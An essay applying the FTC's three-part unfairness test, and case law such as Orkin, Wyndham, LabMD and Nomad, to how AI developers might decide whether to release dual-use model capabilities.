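# Using the FTC unfairness test to decide which AI capabilities to release

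## What is the unfairness test, and what would it be asked to decide?

The unfairness test is a three-part rule in United States consumer-protection law. A business practice is unfair when it substantially injures consumers or is likely to, they cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and the practice's benefits do not outweigh it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the rule under Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act. Congress added the test to the Act as Section 5(n) in 1994, after thirty years of argument over how much an agency should be able to forbid under a vague word like "unfair".

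Companies that build the most capable AI models face a similar choice when a new model has an ability that is both useful and dangerous, such as finding security flaws in software. They must decide whether to give that ability to everyone, some people or nobody. Injury, avoidability and benefits all bear on the decision. How far the legal test could guide it depends first on how officials and judges now interpret those three elements.

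### Deception and unfairness

Congress created the FTC in 1914 with power over "unfair methods of competition", and in 1938 added "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" so that the agency could protect consumers directly. In the *Testimony of the Federal Trade Commission* (2026), its commissioners told a Senate committee that it is the only federal agency with a legal duty both to protect consumers and to promote competition in most sectors of the economy. They also acknowledged that the agency had lost its main way of winning refunds for fraud victims. It had relied on one provision of the FTC Act for forty years, until the Supreme Court held in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* that the provision does not authorise refunds. Luke Herrine notes in *Unfairness, Reconstructed* (2025) that most states also have some version of the ban on unfair or deceptive practices, and that many let private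 citizens sue under it.

"Unfair" and "deceptive" are separate offences. Deception means misleading consumers who are acting reasonably, and the misleading point must be "material", which the FTC's policy statement on deception defines as likely to affect what a consumer does or decides about a product. The FTC does not have to weigh costs against benefits to prove deception. In a 2003 paper giving his own views, J. Howard Beales, who then ran the FTC's Bureau of Consumer Protection, described this as a shortcut, because the law assumes that a material falsehood would fail a cost-benefit test, given that lies to customers rarely have benefits. In an unfairness case, the FTC cannot make that assumption and must weigh the costs and benefits.

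A tractor case from the 1980s shows that a company's conduct can be unfair without being deceptive. International Harvester sold tractors on which hot fuel could spurt from the tank and explode, and did not tell buyers. The accident rate was so low, below 0.001 percent, that the tractors were still fit for ordinary use, and the commissioners concluded that the company's silence was not deceptive. They still found it unfair because the injuries were severe, a warning would have cost the company very little, and buyers had no other way to learn of the danger.

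The unfairness test also protects people whom nobody has misled. Beales gives the example of a spammer who put strangers' e-mail addresses in the "from" line of his messages, so that thousands of undeliverable e-mails bounced back to them. The strangers had not relied on anything the spammer wrote, so a deception claim could not help them, but the FTC could allege that the practice was unfair to them. An AI developer can likewise describe its product honestly and still commit an unfair practice by selling it.

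### From the cigarette rule to Section 5(n)

Congress deliberately left "unfair" undefined in 1914. The D.C. Circuit recounted in *American Financial Services Association v. Federal Trade Commission* (1985) that legislators thought listing every unfair practice would be "an endless task", since businesses would invent new ones as soon as the list was complete. The FTC therefore had to work out the meaning case by case.

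The FTC first set out general criteria for unfairness in 1964, when it moved to regulate cigarette advertising and labelling. It considered whether a practice offended established public policy, whether it was "immoral, unethical, oppressive, or unscrupulous", and whether it caused substantial injury to consumers. Lawyers call these criteria the cigarette rule. In 1972 the Supreme Court quoted them with apparent approval in *FTC v. Sperry & Hutchinson*, although the FTC lost the case. The Court also compared the FTC to a court of equity, which may look past the letter of the law to what is fair.

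The agency took this as encouragement. According to Beales, it treated the criteria as alternatives, so a practice could be unfair solely because it offended public policy or the commissioners' morals, whatever its benefits. One proposed rule would have limited advertisements for over-the-counter drugs to the exact terms that the Food and Drug Administration required on the label. Under this theory, the label rules were "public policy", and the long record of the proceeding contained no inquiry into whether any other truthful wording had ever harmed a buyer.

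The proposal that hurt the FTC most was a ban on advertising directed to children, which the agency defended by arguing that such advertising was immoral and unscrupulous. The *Washington Post* called the FTC the "National Nanny". Congress withheld the agency's funding, which closed it for several days, then suspended the proceeding on children's advertising and barred the agency from making new rules against commercial advertising on the basis that it was unfair. Congress did not reauthorise the agency for fourteen years.

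In December 1980, as Congress prepared hearings, all five FTC commissioners signed a letter to two senators that became the Policy Statement on Unfairness. The statement (FTC, 1980) made unjustified consumer injury the main basis for finding a practice unfair and set out the three requirements that later became law. The commissioners dropped the morality criterion as redundant. They reasoned that truly unethical conduct nearly always injures consumers or violates public policy, and that the agency had never relied on immorality alone. They kept public policy mainly as evidence of injury but reserved the right to act on it alone where a policy was clear enough to settle the matter. The agency backed away from that right in a 1982 letter to two other senators, and Congress removed it in 1994.

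Under Section 5(n), then, the FTC may not call a practice unfair unless it shows that:

- the practice "causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers";
- the injury "is not reasonably avoidable by consumers themselves"; and
- the injury is "not outweighed by countervailing benefits to consumers or to competition".

A federal appeals court interpreted this wording in January 2026 in *FTC v. Corpay*, a case about hidden charges on fuel cards. The FTC filing *Complaint Counsel's Notice of Supplemental Authority* (2026) reproduces the opinion. The judges held that the word "unless" makes all three elements mandatory. The agency "may", but need not, consider public policy along with other evidence, and it may not use policy as "a primary basis" for the finding. In a 2018 data-security case, the same court had suggested that the FTC must base every unfairness finding on some well-established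 policy. The *Corpay* judges called that remark non-binding and wrong.

Because of this history, the test deliberately excludes some objections. Someone who applies it honestly cannot condemn a product for being distasteful or for offending a general sense of national values. They have to find an injury and look for the product's benefits.

### What the elements mean

Most of the working definitions still come from the 1980 statement. Substantial injury usually means lost money, but "unwarranted health and safety risks" can also count. The FTC excluded harm that is "trivial or merely speculative", but added in a footnote that an injury can be substantial if many people each lose a little or if the practice creates "a significant risk of concrete harm". The footnote is important for new technology because it lets the agency act before the harm occurs. How probable the harm must be is a separate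 question, which depends on the meaning of "likely to cause".

Emotional harm does not ordinarily make a practice unfair. The commissioners worried that the agency would end up banning advertisements because some viewers found them offensive, as critics in the advertising industry had predicted. They made an exception for extreme cases where tangible injury is clearly demonstrated, and cited the law against harassing late-night calls by debt collectors as a comparison.

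The second element, avoidability, reflects the FTC's expectation that consumers will compare what is on offer and reject what is bad, and that this pressure will correct most problems. The FTC steps in when a seller creates or exploits "an obstacle to the free exercise of consumer decisionmaking". Some sellers withhold information that buyers need. Others coerce buyers, as when one company's servicemen took home furnaces apart and refused to reassemble them until the owners bought parts or services. Others prey on people in no position to judge, such as cancer patients who are sold fake cures. In *Corpay*, the company had enrolled customers in paid programmes without their knowledge, and an FTC telephone survey found that only about 7 percent of customers had heard about the fees.

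The word "reasonably" matters because, as the commissioners observed, almost any injury is avoidable in theory. A buyer could hire independent experts to test every product first, but that would cost far too much to be practical. Beales argues that the element also stops the agency from overruling informed people. One could argue that fast food and fast cars do more harm than good, but buyers know roughly what they are getting, and Beales thinks an unwise choice calls for consumer education rather than a lawsuit. Critics such as Herrine object that the whole approach relies too much on individual choice.

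Countervailing benefits are the gains to consumers or competition that come with the practice. The FTC will find a practice unfair only if it is "injurious in its net effects". For example, a seller who leaves out complicated technical data makes comparison harder but may also charge less. The agency also counts the drawbacks of stopping the practice, which in its 1980 statement include paperwork, burdens on the flow of information, and weaker incentives to innovate and invest.

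A system that everyone knows criminals will abuse can still pass the test. Beales's best example is credit cards. Shops could cut fraud by requiring the physical card and photo identification for each purchase, but customers would lose convenience, merchants would pay for the checks, and mail-order and internet sales would suffer. Beales thinks those losses probably exceed the cost of the fraud. However, a technology that passes the test for one use may fail it for another. Telephone companies bill calls to the line they came from, with no PIN or other check, and for ordinary calls the convenience easily justifies the occasional error. When sellers of adult entertainment and psychic services used the same billing method, Beales judged that the benefits no longer outweighed the unauthorised charges.

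Public policy can help the FTC judge whether an injury is real and how heavily to weigh it. It can also count in the seller's favour, where a statute affirmatively permits the practice. The 1980 statement gives an example of restraint that is relevant to any highly technical product. The FTC declined a petition for a rule requiring fuller disclosure of the propellants in aerosol cans, because scientific and legislative bodies with more expertise were already studying whether fluorocarbons were safe.

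### A complete case: Orkin

Orkin, a termite and pest control company, began selling "lifetime" guarantees in 1966. The customer paid for an initial treatment and then an annual renewal fee, in an amount stated in the contract. The guarantee lasted as long as the customer kept paying and did not structurally alter the building. For six months in 1968, the company also advertised that the yearly premium "never increases".

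By 1978 Orkin wanted more money from these customers. The facts that follow come from the Eleventh Circuit's *Orkin Exterminating Company Inc v. Federal Trade Commission* (1988). The general counsel of Orkin's parent company at first found no contractual basis for an increase. The company's law firm then advised that at least one of the contracts seemed to have no fixed term, so Orkin could end it after a reasonable period. In early 1980 Orkin's president listed the pros and cons in a memorandum. The only pro was $2,286,614 in additional income, from a 40 percent increase on 232,969 accounts worth $6,017,406 a year, less 5 percent for cancellations. The cons included customer lawsuits, trouble with state regulators, and the possibility that longer-serving employees "might feel that we are going back on our word".

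In August 1980 Orkin began notifying about 207,000 customers that it was raising their fees by 40 percent or to $25, whichever was greater. A customer paying $37 would now owe $51.80. By August 1984 Orkin had increased the fees of 142,902 customers, and it estimated the extra revenue through 1984 at $7,515,674. Officials in seventeen states questioned whether the increases were lawful.

The FTC filed its complaint against Orkin in May 1984, charging unfairness, not deception. An administrative judge ruled against the company the next year and ordered it to restore the old fees, but did not order refunds, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Orkin Trapped Its Customers, Judge Rules; Fee Hike Voided*. The commissioners affirmed the ruling in December 1986. Their final order, the FTC's *In the Matter of Orkin Exterminating Company, Inc* (1986), also required Orkin to notify each affected customer.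 Orkin then took the case to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Georgia and neighbouring states.

The commissioners had found that customers were injured because they were paying more for a service they had already bargained for and had lost the certainty of a fixed price. Beales puts each customer's loss at only about $7 a year, and the president's memorandum implies an average planned increase closer to $10. The court looked at the total, more than $7 million in four years, and held that a small annual loss for each customer did not prevent the injury from being substantial.

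The question of benefits was easy to settle in Orkin's case because customers got no better service for the higher fee. Orkin argued to the commissioners that restoring the old fees would hurt its other customers and its competitors, but they rejected the argument and Orkin did not raise it on appeal. The case is therefore a poor guide to weighing harm against real benefits.

Avoidability was the contested element. Customers could not have seen the increase coming, because nothing in the contracts warned of it. Orkin argued that they could have escaped it afterwards. It pointed to what it called an accommodation program, under which it eventually restored the old fees of about 21,500 people. But it offered this only to customers who complained, and did not tell the rest. At one stage branch managers had instructions to ask anyone who mentioned the 1968 pamphlet to read the exact words aloud.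 If the words matched, the manager had to blame the increase on a computer mistake. Orkin also argued that customers could have moved to a rival. Some rivals testified that they would take over the contracts at the old price, but the sample contracts they attached allowed increases after five or six years, and finding a new firm takes time and effort. More than 42,000 customers did cancel, for reasons not given in the record.

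Orkin argued that a mere breach of contract, with no deceit, lies outside Section 5. The Eleventh Circuit replied that a practice "may be unfair without being deceptive". Orkin also argued that it had relied in good faith on its lawyers. The court assumed this was true but held it irrelevant, because the unfairness standard concerns the effect on consumers, regardless of the company's state of mind. On this reasoning, a developer whose product caused substantial injury could not defend itself by showing that it had meant well or had taken legal advice.

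### A general rule: the credit cases

*Orkin* concerned one company's past conduct. The FTC has also used the test to write a rule in advance for a whole industry, which is closer to what a release policy would do. Its Credit Practices Rule of 1984 restricted several terms in consumer loan contracts. A lenders' association and a South Carolina state agency challenged the restrictions on two of them in *American Financial Services*. One was the wage assignment, which let a lender collect directly from a borrower's employer without going to court. The other was a security interest in household goods, which let a lender seize furniture, linens and kitchenware that the borrower already owned.

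The FTC had gathered evidence on each element of the test. Used furniture fetches little, so lenders rarely seized household goods, but they routinely threatened to do so to frighten borrowers into paying. When lenders did seize goods, replacing them cost borrowers a great deal. Wage assignments took effect without a hearing, and many borrowers lost their jobs after a lender filed one. Lenders with fewer remedies might charge more or lend less, but the FTC concluded that the effect on credit would be marginal, partly because lenders could still sue, garnish wages through the courts and repossess goods bought with the loan.

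The D.C. Circuit accepted the agency's reasons for thinking the injury unavoidable, even though borrowers had signed the contracts. Lenders of the same type in the same area used much the same forms, on a take-it-or-leave-it basis. A borrower who asked what would happen on default would make the lender nervous. Competition did not improve the terms, because a lender who advertised gentler ones would attract the customers most likely to default. Default usually followed from events outside the borrower's control.

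The challengers argued that the FTC had no business interfering where there was no deception, coercion or concealment, and that it was playing national nanny again. The majority disagreed, with one judge dissenting, and held that the agency may also act where a seller takes advantage of an existing obstacle in the market. But it said the FTC cannot intervene merely because it believes consumers are not getting the "best deal".

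The test also led the FTC to reject a restriction on lenders. The FTC had proposed eleven restrictions in 1975 and kept six. Beales reports that it dropped a ban on clauses that make debtors pay the lender's legal fees because it calculated that the costs of a ban would exceed the benefits. The FTC can evidently use the test's elements to sort good restrictions from bad ones before any individual borrower comes to court. But it relied on two national studies, public hearings and nine years of work after the first proposal, and it was judging practices that lenders had followed for a long time. A developer with a new model has no comparable record of injuries.

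### Four ways to release a capability

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so a model can leave the frontier when better ones appear. "General-purpose" means that one model can do many kinds of work, such as writing software, answering medical questions and drafting contracts. A developer may have serious doubts about one of these abilities and no hesitation about most of the others, so it makes sense to decide about capabilities one at a time.

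Suppose again that the model is very good at finding security flaws in software, which helps both the people who repair software and the people who break into it. The developer has roughly four options. It could withhold the capability, for instance by keeping the model in-house. It could limit access to vetted users, such as security firms whose identity and purpose it has checked. It could release the capability to everyone with safeguards, such as filters that block misuse or monitoring of accounts. Or it could release it to everyone without safeguards. These options overlap in practice, since a company may begin with vetted users and widen access later.

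The elements of the unfairness test fit this choice fairly well. The injury is the break-ins that the model makes possible. Avoidability depends on whether the owners of vulnerable systems could protect themselves in time and at a cost they could bear. The countervailing benefits are the repair of flaws that defenders find, and the savings and convenience of not checking every user. Each safeguard resembles a remedy in an FTC case, and the burdens it imposes should also be weighed.

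The test is a looser fit for release decisions than this suggests. A court decides only whether a practice is unfair, whereas a developer has four options, several of which might pass, and Section 5(n) doesn't require it to choose the best of them. The burden of proof is also a problem. The FTC must establish all three elements, so a practice stands when evidence is missing, and Beales adds that the agency should stay out of cases where harms and benefits are closely balanced. That restraint is sensible for a government agency deciding whether to intervene in someone else's business. But a company that applied the same default to its own untested product would release it whenever it didn't know enough, and its own revenue would be at stake in the decision.

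Officials and judges apply the unfairness test to practices in enforcement cases. The question is whether the test can also guide a company that applies it to its own AI capabilities before release, when most of the injuries and benefits are still forecasts.

Officials in Washington have so far focused on enforcement. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the FTC to issue a policy statement, within ninety days, on how the ban on unfair and deceptive practices applies to AI models. He asked for an account of the law, not a procedure for developers to follow before a launch. In *Deceptive AI Policy Statement* (2026), a letter sent to the agency the day before the deadline, the Washington advocacy group TechFreedom questioned how much such a statement could contain. At the time, the FTC's website listed thirteen consumer-protection cases involving AI, and none appeared to have produced a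 decision on the merits from a court, the commissioners or an administrative judge. The commissioners in 1980 had decades of rulings to summarise, but TechFreedom argued that today's commissioners could at most explain how they believe the established principles might apply.

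## How has the test been used against weak data security?

The United States has no general law on how well companies must protect their customers' data, so the FTC has policed data security under Section 5. DFRLab (2024), a research group at the Atlantic Council think tank, examined forty-seven cybersecurity cases that the agency brought between 2002 and 2024. The FTC had no general rule listing the measures a company needed, so it alleged that a company's security was not "reasonable" and worked out what that meant case by case. An AI developer deciding on a release faces a similar problem, because it knows that criminals will try to misuse the product and must decide how much precaution is enough.

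Most companies settled. A hotel group and a medical laboratory fought, and their cases reached federal appeals courts, with very different results.

### Three breaches at Wyndham

Wyndham licensed its name to about ninety independently owned hotels. Each hotel kept its guests' names, addresses and card numbers on a computer system connected to Wyndham's network in Phoenix. The facts that follow come from the Third Circuit's *Federal Trade Commission v. Wyndham Worldwide Corporation* (2015). Wyndham had asked the court to dismiss the case before trial, so the judges had to assume that the FTC's allegations were true.

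In April 2008 hackers got into the local network of a hotel in Phoenix. They guessed login names and passwords until they reached an administrator's account on Wyndham's network, then took unencrypted information on more than 500,000 accounts and sent it to an internet domain in Russia. In March 2009 hackers again used an administrator's account, this time to collect the card details of about 50,000 people from 39 hotels. Wyndham didn't notice for two months, until customers complained of fraudulent charges. It then found that more than thirty hotels' systems contained the same malicious software the hackers had used in 2008. Late in 2009 hackers broke in a third time and took the card details of about 69,000 customers from 28 hotels. Wyndham learned of this breach in January 2010, after cardholders complained to a credit card company.

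The FTC said the attacks affected more than 619,000 consumers in total and led to at least $10.6 million in fraud, or roughly $17 a person. It alleged that hotels stored card numbers in readable text, and that at least one system used "micros", after the company that developed it, as both user name and password. Wyndham had knowingly let one hotel connect a computer whose operating system had not had a security update in more than three years. There were no firewalls between the hotels, the corporate network and the internet. After the first attack, nobody checked the network for the software the hackers had left behind.

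Wyndham's website told customers that the company followed "industry standard practices", including encryption and firewalls. The FTC's deception claim over this statement was not part of the appeal, but the agency also used the statement to support its unfairness claim. It argued that guests could not have avoided the injury by booking elsewhere, since Wyndham had told them that their data was safe. The judges found this plausible. They acknowledged an argument that guests could not have protected themselves even without the misleading statement, but did not decide it.

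### Why the hackers' guilt did not excuse the company

Wyndham argued that a business does not treat its customers unfairly when the business is itself the victim of a crime. The Third Circuit could think of no authority for this. It noted that Section 5(n) covers practices that are "likely to cause" injury, so a practice can be unfair before any criminal has acted. It also relied on the ordinary negligence principle that if conduct is careless because of the risk that someone will commit a crime, the crime does not relieve the careless party of responsibility. Wyndham did not argue that the break-ins were unforeseeable, and the court thought that argument would have been especially implausible for the second and third.

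The company also warned that the FTC's theory would let the agency regulate the locks on hotel doors or sue supermarkets that were sloppy about sweeping up banana peels. The judges called this "alarmist to say the least" and replied that a supermarket should not be immune from liability if it left out so many peels that 619,000 customers fell.

It also argued that Congress would not have passed separate data laws for credit reporting, financial institutions and children's websites if the FTC already had general power over security. The judges disagreed, because those laws did things that Section 5 did not, such as requiring the agency to write rules.

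### What a company is entitled to know in advance

Wyndham's other main argument was that it lacked fair notice. The constitutional guarantee of due process forbids the government to punish people under a law that doesn't fairly warn them what it prohibits. As the judges read its briefs, Wyndham was complaining that the FTC had never told companies which specific security measures they needed, not that it had no warning that weak security could ever count as unfair. It claimed a right to know the required measures with "ascertainable certainty", a demanding standard that courts apply when they defer to an agency's interpretation of the law.

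Wyndham had undermined this argument itself by insisting, seven times by the court's count, that the judges should not defer to any FTC ruling on cybersecurity. The judges accepted that position and said they would interpret the statute themselves, so Wyndham was entitled only to fair notice of what the statute means. Because the statute is a civil law on economic activity, that standard is easy to meet. A company has fair notice if it can reasonably foresee that a court could find its conduct unfair.

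The Third Circuit thought Wyndham had plenty of warning. In 2007 the FTC had published a guidebook for businesses that recommended firewalls, strong passwords and a plan for responding to breaches. In 2006 it had issued a complaint against CardSystems Solutions, which had also failed to protect personal information. The judges compared the two complaints and found that every allegation against CardSystems closely matched one against Wyndham. Wyndham's first two breaches had also given it warning before the third.

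A court would probably reject an AI developer's argument that nobody had written a rule for its kind of model. The court would ask whether the developer could have foreseen that its conduct might fail the three-part test. Published guidance, complaints against other companies and the developer's own past incidents would count against it.

### The test as an inequality

The judges also described the test as "a cost-benefit analysis" that a company should have been doing itself. It considers the probability and expected size of the harm consumers cannot reasonably avoid at a given level of security, and the costs to consumers of investing in stronger security.

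This closely resembles a well-known formula from the law of negligence. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a barge broke loose in New York harbour and sank. Its attendant had been ashore for twenty-one hours, and Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the owner should have kept someone on board. He reasoned that it depends on the burden of the precaution (B), the probability of the accident (P) and the size of the loss (L). Leaving out the precaution is negligent if

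B < P × L

The *Wyndham* reading can be written in the same form:

C < P × U

Here C is the cost to consumers of stronger security, and U is the part of the loss they could not reasonably have avoided. Better security reduces the risk without removing it, so a more exact version compares C with how much the extra security would reduce P × U.

The biggest difference between the Hand formula and the *Wyndham* reading of the unfairness test is that the *Wyndham* reading leaves out losses customers could reasonably avoid. Suppose a hotel chain has a one-in-five chance each year of a breach costing $10 million, and customers could easily undo $4 million of that loss by reporting false charges. Better security would cut the chance to one in twenty. Under the Hand formula, the improvement is worth $1.5 million a year, because the expected loss falls from $2 million to $500,000. Under the *Wyndham*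 reading, only $6 million of the loss counts, so the improvement is worth $900,000 a year. If it costs $1.2 million a year, the chain is negligent if it goes without the improvement, but it is not acting unfairly.

Negligence law also considers a victim's conduct, but separately, by asking whether the person suing was careless. Under Section 5(n), the FTC has to show from the start that consumers could not reasonably have avoided the injury. For an AI capability that helps people break into computers, this requirement may exclude little of the harm. Many victims would never have used the model or known it existed, and they may have no low-cost way to protect themselves.

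The cost term differs too. Hand's B is the burden on whoever should have taken the precaution, while the Third Circuit referred to costs to consumers, which would include higher prices and lost convenience. These costs are small for hotel guests, since hardly anyone minds whether a hotel encrypts its card records, but they may be large for users of an AI model, because the surest precaution is to withhold a capability they want.

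No judge ever worked out these numbers for Wyndham. The Third Circuit ruled only that the case could go ahead, and the company settled in December 2015. Precise figures might not have mattered much, because the FTC alleged that Wyndham had no firewalls at critical points and no encryption for certain files, not just weak ones. When a company leaves out a cheap, standard precaution, rough estimates are enough to show that the expected harm outweighs the cost of preventing it. The formula is much less helpful to a company that has taken the standard precautions and is deciding whether to add another.

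### LabMD and the order to be reasonable

LabMD tested medical samples for cancer. Around 2005 someone, presumably the company's billing manager, installed the file-sharing program LimeWire on the billing manager's work computer, against company policy. She had marked her documents folder for sharing, so anyone on the network could open its contents, and two to five million people were logged in at a time. According to Judge Tjoflat's (2018) opinion for the Eleventh Circuit in *LabMD, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission*, from July 2007 to May 2008 the folder contained a 1,718-page file on 9,300 people, with names, dates of birth, social security numbers and codes for laboratory tests.

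In February 2008 Tiversa, a data-security company, downloaded the file and then tried to sell LabMD its services. As part of its usual sales pitch, it falsely claimed that the file was spreading and that others were searching for it. LabMD refused, and in 2009 Tiversa arranged for the FTC to receive the file.

In 2013 the FTC issued a complaint against LabMD that listed seven general failings, including poor staff training, out-of-date operating systems and no adequate way to detect unauthorised software, and alleged that together they amounted to an unfair practice. An administrative judge dismissed the case because the FTC had not proved that consumers had suffered substantial injury or were likely to. The commissioners reversed that ruling in July 2016. They found that disclosing the file had itself harmed patients' privacy, and that exposing it on the network was likely to cause substantial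 injury, although the meaning of "likely" was in dispute. They ordered LabMD, which had by then stopped operating, to set up a security programme "reasonably designed" to protect personal information.

In June 2018 the Eleventh Circuit set the order aside because nobody could tell what LabMD had to do to obey it. The judges assumed for the sake of argument that LabMD's security had been unfair, and they inferred that the FTC had taken its standard from the law of negligence. The same court disowned the opinion's remark about well-established policy in *Corpay*, but the ruling on the order did not depend on that remark.

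Tjoflat illustrated the problem with an imagined hearing. The FTC returns to court and complains that LabMD has not adopted some measure, x. LabMD's expert testifies that a reasonable programme does not need x, and an equally qualified expert for the FTC testifies that it does. Nothing in the order settles which expert is right, so the judge cannot find a violation. If the judge orders x anyway, the FTC may come back for y and then z, until the court is managing the company's business. At the time, each violation of an order could cost a company up to $41,484, or that much per day for a continuing violation. The judges thought punishing someone for breaking such a vague order could violate due process.

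*Wyndham* and *LabMD* can be reconciled, even though one court accepted a general standard and the other rejected a general order. A court can apply a general standard to past conduct with all the evidence in front of it. An order needs to be more precise because it governs one company's future conduct and exposes it to penalties if it fails to comply. The Eleventh Circuit suggested that a narrow order could have worked, such as one requiring LabMD to make it impossible for employees to install unauthorised programs.

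The ruling affected more than LabMD. *LabMD Beats FTC in Cybersecurity Appeal* (2018), by the law firm Debevoise, pointed out that most of the FTC's existing consent orders on data security had similar wording. A consent order is a settlement that binds the company but is not a court ruling on the law. The firm suggested that the FTC might have to tailor future orders to the specific deficiencies it found.

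### What recent orders require

Recent consent orders are far more specific. In May 2025 the FTC finalised one with GoDaddy, a web hosting company. The FTC's *GoDaddy Complaint* alleged that the company had been "blind to vulnerabilities and threats" in its hosting systems. It alleged that GoDaddy had failed to keep an inventory of its equipment, manage software updates, log security events or use multi-factor authentication, which requires more than a password to log in, and that several breaches followed.

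The order addresses each of these points. GoDaddy must require phishing-resistant multi-factor authentication for all employees and contractors who use the hosting service, and offer customers at least one option that does not depend on a phone number, according to the law firm ZwillGen. It must scan for vulnerabilities and test its defences at least once a year. The order also covers GoDaddy's APIs, the channels through which other companies' software sends instructions to its systems. GoDaddy must secure these connections, limit how many requests a user can send and monitor the traffic for attacks, according to another firm, Alston & Bird. It must also pay for outside assessments every two years for twenty years.

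Illuminate Education sells software to schools. Between December 2021 and January 2022, a hacker gained access to the records of 10.1 million students, including dates of birth and health-related information. According to Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington, the FTC alleged that the hacker used the login of an employee who had left more than three years earlier, and that the company had stored student data as plain text. When the FTC finalised its order in June 2026, it noted that a vendor had warned the company of numerous weaknesses almost two years before the breach.

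Several requirements in the FTC's *In the Matter of Illuminate Education, Inc., Decision and Order* correspond directly to these failings. Illuminate must:

- cut off an employee's access within 30 days of the end of their need for it;
- encrypt student data both in storage and in transit;
- require multi-factor authentication that resists phishing and does not rely on phone calls or text messages;
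- scan its networks for vulnerabilities every four months and hire or assign people to try to break in at least once a year; and
- delete data that it does not reasonably need for its services, unless its customers ask it to keep them.

An outside assessor approved by an FTC official must check all this every two years for ten years, and may not rely mainly on what management says. Each safeguard must reflect how much sensitive data is at risk and how likely the risk is to occur. These are the L and P of the Hand formula, so the company has to redo part of the calculation whenever it reviews its safeguards.

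A commentary on Mondaq, a site that republishes law firms' articles, criticized the proposed version of this order as too general. It contrasted the order with a settlement that California, New York and Connecticut had reached with Illuminate, in which the states collected $5.1 million in penalties and required specific controls, such as quarterly reviews of access in New York. The criticism seems a little harsh. Radical Compliance's *FTC Nails Ed Tech Company on Security Failures* (2025) shows that the proposed order already included the 30-day limit, encryption and multi-factor authentication. But Illuminate and the FTC could still disagree about what terms such as "strong passwords" and "properly configured firewalls" require.

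### Nomad: releasing code without testing it

The security case most like an AI release involves Illusory Systems, which did business as Nomad and ran a cryptocurrency "bridge" that let people move digital assets from one blockchain to another. This account comes from the FTC's *In the Matter of Illusory Systems, Inc., Complaint*, published in December 2025 with a proposed settlement. Nomad neither admitted nor denied the allegations.

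In June 2022 Nomad updated the bridge's code in response to a security audit. The new code contained a mistake that let people withdraw assets that were not theirs. Hackers began exploiting it on 1 August. As word of the method spread, hundreds of nearly identical withdrawals followed, and within hours the bridge had lost nearly all its assets, worth about $186 million. "White hat" hackers took some of the assets to keep them from thieves, and returned them. Nomad recovered about $37.5 million in all, but users lost more than $100 million.

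According to the FTC, Nomad had mostly tested whether its code accepted valid instructions. It had not properly tested whether the code rejected invalid ones, although it was easy to foresee that people would send them. Months earlier, an engineer had told the chief executive that the rush to release code was preventing proper tests and had already let a serious flaw reach users. A possible business partner had warned that updates themselves were risky.

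Nomad also had no "circuit breaker", a mechanism that would have stopped the bridge when withdrawals looked suspicious, although it had written on one of its marketing pages about the "absurdity of letting $100M exit in one transaction without any circuit breakers". During the attack, the company relied on an engineer who was on a plane and sent snippets of code to a colleague by chat. The attackers had emptied the bridge by the time the company shut it down.

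The FTC's *In the Matter of Illusory Systems, Inc., Agreement Containing Consent Order* would require Nomad to adopt secure development and testing practices and monitor its services for unusual activity. Any system that allows irrevocable actions, such as some transfers, would need a way to pause or limit it quickly when it behaves unexpectedly. If that is technically impossible, a named executive would have to explain why in a sworn statement within ninety days. Once such an order is final, each violation can cost up to $51,744, according to the FTC.

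The FTC alleged that Nomad could have prevented or limited the loss through "readily available and relatively low-cost measures". The FTC gave no cost figures for those measures, and because Nomad agreed to settle, the agency didn't have to prove the allegation to a judge.

### Are settlements a form of law?

The modern standard of reasonable security rests largely on settlements like these, which leaves it open to criticism. Companies settle for many reasons, including the cost of a trial, and a settlement contains no finding that they broke the law. In *Wyndham*, the Third Circuit agreed with the company that consent orders were "of little use" for understanding what Section 5 specifically requires, since they contain no admission of liability and deal with future conduct. The FTC Act also gives consent orders less force than litigated ones. When a litigated order has condemned a practice,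 the FTC can seek penalties from other companies that knowingly engage in it, but a consent order does not give the agency that power.

The usual reply is that companies can learn from settlements without being bound by them. DFRLab concluded from its forty-seven cases that the FTC had in effect built a body of "reasonable" cybersecurity practices. Radical Compliance called the Illuminate order a "blueprint" for security programmes, and another article on Mondaq described it as a succinct list of what the agency now considers reasonable. The Third Circuit gave weight to the complaints that accompany settlements. The commissioners must vote to issue a complaint, so a complaint shows companies with similar practices that the agency thinks those practices fail the test.

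The judges in *Wyndham* asked how a company in 2008 would have known to look at these documents, and the FTC's lawyer could only answer that a careful general counsel would. This is less of a concern now that law firms circulate summaries of each new order.

The reply is partly persuasive. A company that reads the orders will learn which omissions are likely to get it into trouble. It will learn much less about how the FTC weighs costs against benefits, because the orders rarely show any weighing and most concern companies that had already suffered a serious breach. AI developers have far fewer cases to read; TechFreedom counted only thirteen in early 2026.

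### How much of this applies to an AI release?

The reasoning about criminals applies most easily to attacks on the developer itself. If hackers steal a model, or get past an identity check meant to limit a capability to vetted users, the developer is in much the same position as Wyndham. The developer can foresee the attempt, and the hackers' guilt would not excuse poor defences. The cases are less helpful when a paying customer misuses the product as sold, because the FTC did not accuse Wyndham of selling anything to the hackers.

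Many of the precautions also carry over. Developers that sell access to their models through APIs can limit requests and monitor traffic, as GoDaddy must. A developer that tests its misuse filter with plainly worded requests but never with disguised ones is testing much as Nomad did. A way to pause the system is equally useful to a developer that runs a model on its own computers. But once a developer has published the model's files for anyone to download, it cannot recall them, so it needs to take precautions before release.

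Standard practice is much harder to identify. The FTC's complaint against Nomad lists six failures, each beginning "Contrary to widely-accepted", followed by coding practices, information management practices or industry norms. The agency could write this because programmers have tested software and businesses have secured networks for decades. There may be no accepted practice for a capability that no company has released before. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) described AI evaluation as a field with serious problems of scientific validity, and cited a survey in which developers said that machine learning took more effort to test than ordinary software. Models have improved enormously since then, but one with new abilities may still need tests that nobody has devised.

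Raji and colleagues also argued that weighing a product's benefits against its drawbacks makes sense only if the product works. The same applies to safeguards, so a developer that counts on a filter to halve the risk of a release has to know that the filter does so. Raji and colleagues reviewed 283 AI failures between 2012 and 2021 and listed missing safety features and failure under attack among the common types.

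The harm from releasing an AI capability is also harder to measure than the harm from a data breach. After Wyndham's breaches, there was a count of stolen accounts and a figure for fraud, and by the third breach the company could learn from the first two. A developer can study how people misused its previous models, but it has to guess how much more harm a new ability will cause. Even after release, someone whose computer was broken into may never learn whether the intruder used a model.

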